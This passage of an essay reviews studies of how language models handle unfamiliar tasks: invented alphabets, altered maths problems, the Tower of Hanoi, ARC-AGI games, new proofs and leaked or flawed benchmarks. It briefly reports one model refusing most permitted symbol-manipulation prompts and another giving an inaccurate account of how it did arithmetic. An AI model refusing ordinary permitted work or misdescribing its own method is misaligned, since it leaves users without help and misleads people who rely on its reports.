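compared with 1 bit for a model that predicts 0.5. The loss now depends on which mechanism is the real one, so ordinary gradient descent pushes the model towards the right answer. Pearl said that the training objective makes no difference as long as the data are observational, and that remains true, but data from a model's own actions aren't observational. Developers already collect some data like this when they reward language models for writing programs that work. A model that changes one line, runs the program again and sees a different result has carried out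 an intervention.

Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning reaches "level one and three-fourths" of the ladder. A machine that has played many games of chess can learn that one move wins more often than another, but he said it can infer nothing about a third move it hasn't tried, or about doing A and B together when it has only tried them separately. He seems too pessimistic about untried moves, because trained networks routinely evaluate chess positions they have never seen. But the gap he identifies in learning about combinations is real. Two medicines may each be safe alone and dangerous together, and no number of separate trials can rule that out. With 20 medicines there are over a million possible combinations, so any learner, including a pharmacologist, has to assume something about how effects combine.

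Some experiments are also much harder to run than others. A language model can test a program thousands of times in a day, but researchers can't repeatedly ban cigarettes in otherwise identical countries to measure the effect. When scientists can't run such experiments, they combine limited evidence with a causal model they can't prove, try to refute that model, and revise the part that fails. Pearl said in 2023 that no machine could yet revise a theory this way, but he expected that a machine that could do so and also choose its own experiments would eventually become smarter than scientists.

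## How language models do on tasks unlike their training

A model that has learned general rules should be able to use them on problems unlike any it trained on. Such problems are hard to find when a model has trained on much of the internet, so researchers have invented new puzzles or altered familiar problems so that the usual answer is wrong. More recently, they have also asked models to prove statements that nobody had proved.

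### An alphabet in the wrong order

If a b c d changes to a b c e, most people say i j k l should change to i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave puzzles of this kind to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. Harder versions doubled the letters or reversed the string, and some moved from letters to words, so that "cold cool warm" should become "cold cool hot". GPT-3 did better than the students overall. It also did better than another 40 students at finding the missing entry in a three-by-three grid of digits, a test that Webb and colleagues invented. They concluded that GPT-3 could reason by analogy without direct training on these tasks.

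However, the alphabet is among the most familiar sequences. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) reported that GPT-3 did badly when the puzzles used an invented alphabet, while people still did well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested people and three GPT models on alphabets with up to 20 letters rearranged, and on short alphabets of symbols. Each prompt included the full alphabet. People did about equally well on every alphabet, but the models did much worse on the unfamiliar ones. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75% of the simplest puzzles and GPT-4 solved 45%. On the hardest puzzles, people solved only 26% and GPT-4 solved 20%.

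Lewis and Mitchell altered the digit grids too. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on the accuracy of people or models. When the gap was moved away from the bottom right corner, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. With the gap in its usual place, the answer is the next item in the text, which is what pre-training teaches a model to predict.

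Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the invented alphabets test counting as well as analogy. One of their puzzles uses an alphabet that begins with x y l k w b f z t and later contains the run j r q a h v g m.

In the example, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. The letter v is 16th in this alphabet and m is 18th, so the last letter moves forward two places. Since f is 7th and t is 9th, the answer is k w b t. A person can find the answer by running a finger along the alphabet, but language models were known to be bad at counting items in a list.

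Webb and colleagues therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. Without being told to, it wrote short programs that looked up the position of each letter. It did about as well as people, solving 70 of 120 puzzles, and its score hardly changed with a second new alphabet. Its correct answers always came with an accurate statement of the rule. On one type of puzzle it got nine out of ten wrong, because it answered as if letters moved one place, without running a program to check.

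Many of GPT-4's other mistakes were reasonable. In one puzzle, x k l y w changes to x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the puzzle's alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters has the same effect. For h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j. As with Marcus's binary numbers, the example doesn't determine a single answer. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, 46% of GPT-4's errors followed an alternative rule that fitted the example, compared with 39% of people's errors.

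The reply doesn't isolate the effect of counting, though. Webb and colleagues told the version without programs to give only its answer, while the version with programs also wrote out its reasoning, which may have helped by itself. Another experiment suggests that counting isn't the whole explanation. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave simple letter puzzles to adults, children aged seven to nine, and four models, then used the same rules with the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols.

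| | Latin alphabet | Greek alphabet | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

When Stevenson and colleagues asked only which symbol came before or after another, Claude 3.5 did about as well as it had with ordinary letters. It could follow the order of the new list but was worse at using it in an analogy. The researchers also limited each answer to ten tokens, which left the models no room to reason or write a program.

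These studies are good evidence that models from 2023 and 2024, when they had to answer immediately, depended on familiar alphabets much more than eight-year-olds do. They are weaker evidence about models that reason before answering, which neither Lewis and Mitchell nor Stevenson and colleagues tested.

### Five small kiwis

School mathematics allows a similar test, because changing the names and numbers in a problem doesn't change the method. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, generated 50 variants of each of 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular public test. They tested 25 models and reported that accuracy fell on the variants, and fell more when the numbers changed than when only the names did. They suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

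The models' accuracy fell further when Mirzadeh and colleagues added conditions to the problems. One problem is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs \$0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and \$0.50 a minute after that, which comes to \$31. A harder version lowers the price to \$0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, for a total of \$24. The hardest adds a 25% discount on bills over \$10, so the answer is \$18. The researchers point out that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps grew, but they note that an extra condition can add more than one step. The discount, for instance, requires comparing the bill with a threshold and then calculating a percentage.

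They also found it striking that a model's score varied between sets of variants, even when only the names differed. They wouldn't expect this of a pupil who understood the mathematics. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on the 50 sets were more than 12 points apart. However, random slips alone could produce a gap that large. If a pupil knew the method but slipped at random on a fifth of all questions, their best and worst scores over 50 tests of 100 questions each would typically be about 18 points apart.

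Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models and asked whether chance could explain the lower scores on the variants. They found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the original problems, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range did not increase significantly. Allowing for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of the eight models.

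Of the remaining failures, Phi-2's disappeared when it could write a program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it interpreted the problems correctly but made calculation errors. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except reliance on patterns from training. A real change may not be statistically significant, especially with only 100 original questions. Even so, the experiment is much weaker evidence against reasoning in general than Mirzadeh and colleagues first suggested.

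That criticism doesn't apply to the paper's most famous problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is $44 + 58 + 88 = 190$. Both Llama3-8B and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Irrelevant remarks like this lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy by over 65% and the stronger o1-preview's by about 17 percentage points. Seeing eight worked solutions to the same problem without the remark didn't help some models, though others improved a lot.

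*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) adds harmless filler of the same length as the misleading remark to test whether any extra text would confuse a model. Filler without digits made no detectable difference. Filler that contained the same number as the misleading remark lowered accuracy by five to seven points, and the remark itself lowered it by about ten. So the stray number accounts for part of the drop, and the rest comes from the remark sounding relevant. This is a weakness, but a pupil who has learned that every number in a school problem matters might make the same mistake, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test any pupils.

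Newer models differ widely in how well they handle changes to a problem's format. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 such changes to problems from a mathematics competition for strong school students. GPT-5.4's score fell by only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while open models lost far more and some scored zero on certain kinds of distorted text. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer most prompts that required manipulating symbols. A refusal lowers the score as much as a mistake does, but it isn't evidence of bad reasoning. The GPT-5.4 and Gemini results show that a language model can keep most of its accuracy when the format changes. They don't show how the developers achieved this, though they may have trained the models on distorted problems.

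### Too many discs

In 2025 some of the same Apple researchers tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, *The Illusion of Thinking*). One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Giving them the correct algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Landgrebe and Smith cite the study as a sign that such models can't cope with text unlike their training data.

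The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with $n$ discs has $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. At ten tokens a move, writing out the fifteen-disc solution would take over 300,000 tokens, more than the models could write in one answer. Critics of the study also pointed out that some of its larger river-crossing puzzles have no solution, and that the models scored zero for not solving them.

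These objections don't explain every failure, because accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had already collapsed at around ten discs. But ten discs take at least 1,023 moves, and a solver that has learned the rule and gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing them without a mistake. Few people could do so on paper either. Asking for a program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs would better test whether a model has learned the rule, although the puzzle appears in so many textbooks that the model could recall such a program.

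### Grids and games without instructions

Chollet designed his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to make recall much less useful. In each task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and then has to apply it to a new grid. In one simple kind of task, the first grid contains several green outlines, some closed and some with a gap, and in the second grid the closed ones are filled with yellow. The solver then has to fill the closed outlines in a grid where the outlines are different. Every task has its own rule, and the organisers keep some tasks private.

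Early language models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-1. The version of o3 that Chollet praised in December 2024 scored 76% within the contest's cost limit, and 88% with about 170 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public training tasks. So both practice on similar tasks and a longer search probably contributed to its scores. By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 98% at \$0.52 a task. That is too little money to pay for an enormous search, but practice could still explain part of the score.

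The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published a harder second version in 2025 and a third, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small computer games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and how to win, then play through levels that get harder. People can solve all the games. The best language model scored 0.5% at launch. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another, as the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

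Those two scores come from the same model and were published on the same day, but the tests used different harnesses. A harness is the program that passes each new screen to the model and sends the model's action back to the game. The Standard harness, which gave 62.7%, works the same way for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness, which gave 99.9%, uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the record of earlier events that it can read when choosing its next move. The ARC Prize Foundation considers the lower score the fair one for comparing models.

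The lower score shows what the network can do alone, but the higher one also matters to whether a system built on a language model could be AGI. The network had the abilities needed to solve nearly all the games, but it could use them reliably only with better management of its context. Similarly, the assistants discussed earlier save notes because their weights no longer change.

Games without instructions also require players to experiment, because they can learn what a key does only by pressing it. Astra's scores are therefore evidence that a language model can discover simple causal relations by acting, in a much richer setting than Lampinen and colleagues' five-variable worlds. They don't prove that it would do so outside games of this kind. A developer can generate thousands of practice games, and Lake and Baroni's network generalised well to new grammars from the family it had practised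 on but badly beyond that family. People who do well at these games have usually played others as well. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

Asking a model for its rule as well as its answer can help distinguish abstraction from a lucky shortcut. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) did this with simpler grid tasks built around basic concepts. When the grids were written out as text, some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on surface features more often than people's did and captured the intended concept less often, so accuracy overstated the models' abstraction. When the grids were shown as pictures, the models gave many fewer correct answers but often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it, so accuracy understated their abstraction.

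The rule a model states may not be the one it used. Claude, for example, described carrying the 1 when it had added by another method. A rule based on surface features may also fit all the examples given, as when swapping two letters gives the same result as sorting them. Testing the stated rule on new grids where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers would be more informative than judging its wording.

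### Proofs that nobody had written

Proving a new theorem is a demanding test because there is no published proof to recall. *Gödel Test* (2025) describes an early attempt in which mathematicians gave GPT-5 five new but fairly easy conjectures. The model produced nearly correct proofs for three. It did well when a single, straightforward line of reasoning was enough, but badly when it had to combine techniques. On the fifth problem, it found the algorithm the mathematicians had in mind but could not analyse it correctly. They warn that some of its arguments looked right but were fundamentally wrong.

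Even here it is hard to be sure that a problem is new. One of the researchers recalls a conference talk around 2010 at which a speaker presented the solution to a conjecture, and a senior colleague said that Russian mathematicians had solved it in the 1960s. A model with the Russian paper in its training data might reproduce the solution and appear to have discovered it.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without such a proof could contain errors, so for now they are best treated as claims. A Lean proof is much stronger evidence, but mathematicians still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that the result is new.

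If even a few dozen of these results survive scrutiny, then a system built on a language model has done something it could not have done by reciting its training data. People prove most theorems by recombining known techniques, which a critic might say is all the system did, and GPT-5 had difficulty choosing which techniques to combine. A stronger objection is that a collection of successes doesn't show how reliable the system is, because it doesn't include how many attempts failed or what each success cost. To measure reliability, researchers need to fix a list of open problems in advance, give the model the same budget for each, and report the failures too.

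### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith think high scores in general deserve much less trust than they get. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored near 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of the problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct programs. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

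Leaked solutions inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct programs lower it. About 82 of the 138 problems were flawed, so a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the solutions could have failed up to that many. Past a certain point, a higher score on such a test may be a sign of leaked solutions.

Newer tests are designed to keep their questions out of models' training data. On one of these, SWE-bench Pro, leading models scored roughly 23% when it appeared, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith call the contrast striking but accept that the new problems are also longer and harder. They cite a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting leaked test questions is consistently reliable.

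A test can also lose its value without any leak. Landgrebe and Smith appeal to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Developers compete on published tests, so they choose training data and methods that raise those scores. Similarly, coaching raises a person's IQ score, but the score then predicts less well how that person will do on other tasks. A high score matters for AGI only if it predicts success on problems that nobody prepared the model for, and test designers rarely check whether it does.

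These are good reasons to discount many scores, and the private ARC tasks and machine-checked proofs are partly attempts to address them. Landgrebe and Smith write that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence but are not evidence that it is impossible. A model that fails a faulty test may still have the ability being tested, and a later model may have it even if the current one fails a sound test. Language models were learning unexplained games within months of the 0.5% score in March 2026.

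A claim that no language model could ever do a certain task is false as soon as one does it without having seen the answer, even if it fails on most attempts. This refutes the claim only for that task, and critics usually have a broader ability in mind. They can also reply that the task was more familiar than it looked, and sometimes they will be right, as when solutions have leaked into the training data. But if they call every task familiar once a model has solved it, no result could count against them, so they need to say beforehand which tasks they expect models to remain unable to do.

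Landgrebe and Smith predict that models will be unable "to cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material". Read literally, this is already false. Llama-3.1 70B completed patterns of random tokens 95% of the time, and GPT-4 solved puzzles in an alphabet that Webb and colleagues had just made up. Perhaps Landgrebe and Smith mean situations that differ from the training data in some deeper way. If so, they would need to describe the difference precisely enough for someone to test the prediction.

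A list of failures can't settle the question either, because only some failures bear on what a transformer could ever do. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews many of them and distinguishes three kinds, which are failures that stem from the architecture, failures confined to particular applications, and failures that appear when a problem changes slightly. Only the first kind reveals a limit of transformers in general. To show that a failure stems from the architecture, a critic needs a theorem, such as one limiting what a single pass can compute, or evidence that the failure persists through many changes of training. When a model is easily distracted by an irrelevant detail in a maths problem, such as five of the kiwis being small, the failure looks more like the third kind.

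### A horse that could count

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who worked on the letter puzzles with both Lewis and Stevenson, thinks the field lacks adequate ways to measure machine cognition. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. Exams designed for people rely on assumptions about which human abilities go together. If a student passes a bar exam, these assumptions let us infer a good deal about how she would handle a client. We know much less about which abilities go together in a language model, which may prove a theorem but miscount the items in a list.

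Mitchell proposes borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because those psychologists can't assume that a correct response has the usual human explanation. Her cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. Observers found no trickery, but Hans failed when a psychologist had people ask him questions they didn't know the answers to. He had been watching for small, unintended movements that people made when he reached the right number.

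Hans's ordinary score would never have revealed this, however many sums he answered. The experimenter needed a rival explanation and a condition in which it predicted a different result. Several of the studies above use the same design. Filler without digits tests whether length alone confuses a model, and a new alphabet tests whether the model relies on the familiar one. GPT-4 failed the new-alphabet test when it had to answer at once and passed when it could write programs, so its result depended on the conditions as well as the model. Mitchell's approach would treat both results as data about how the system works, instead of choosing one as its true score.
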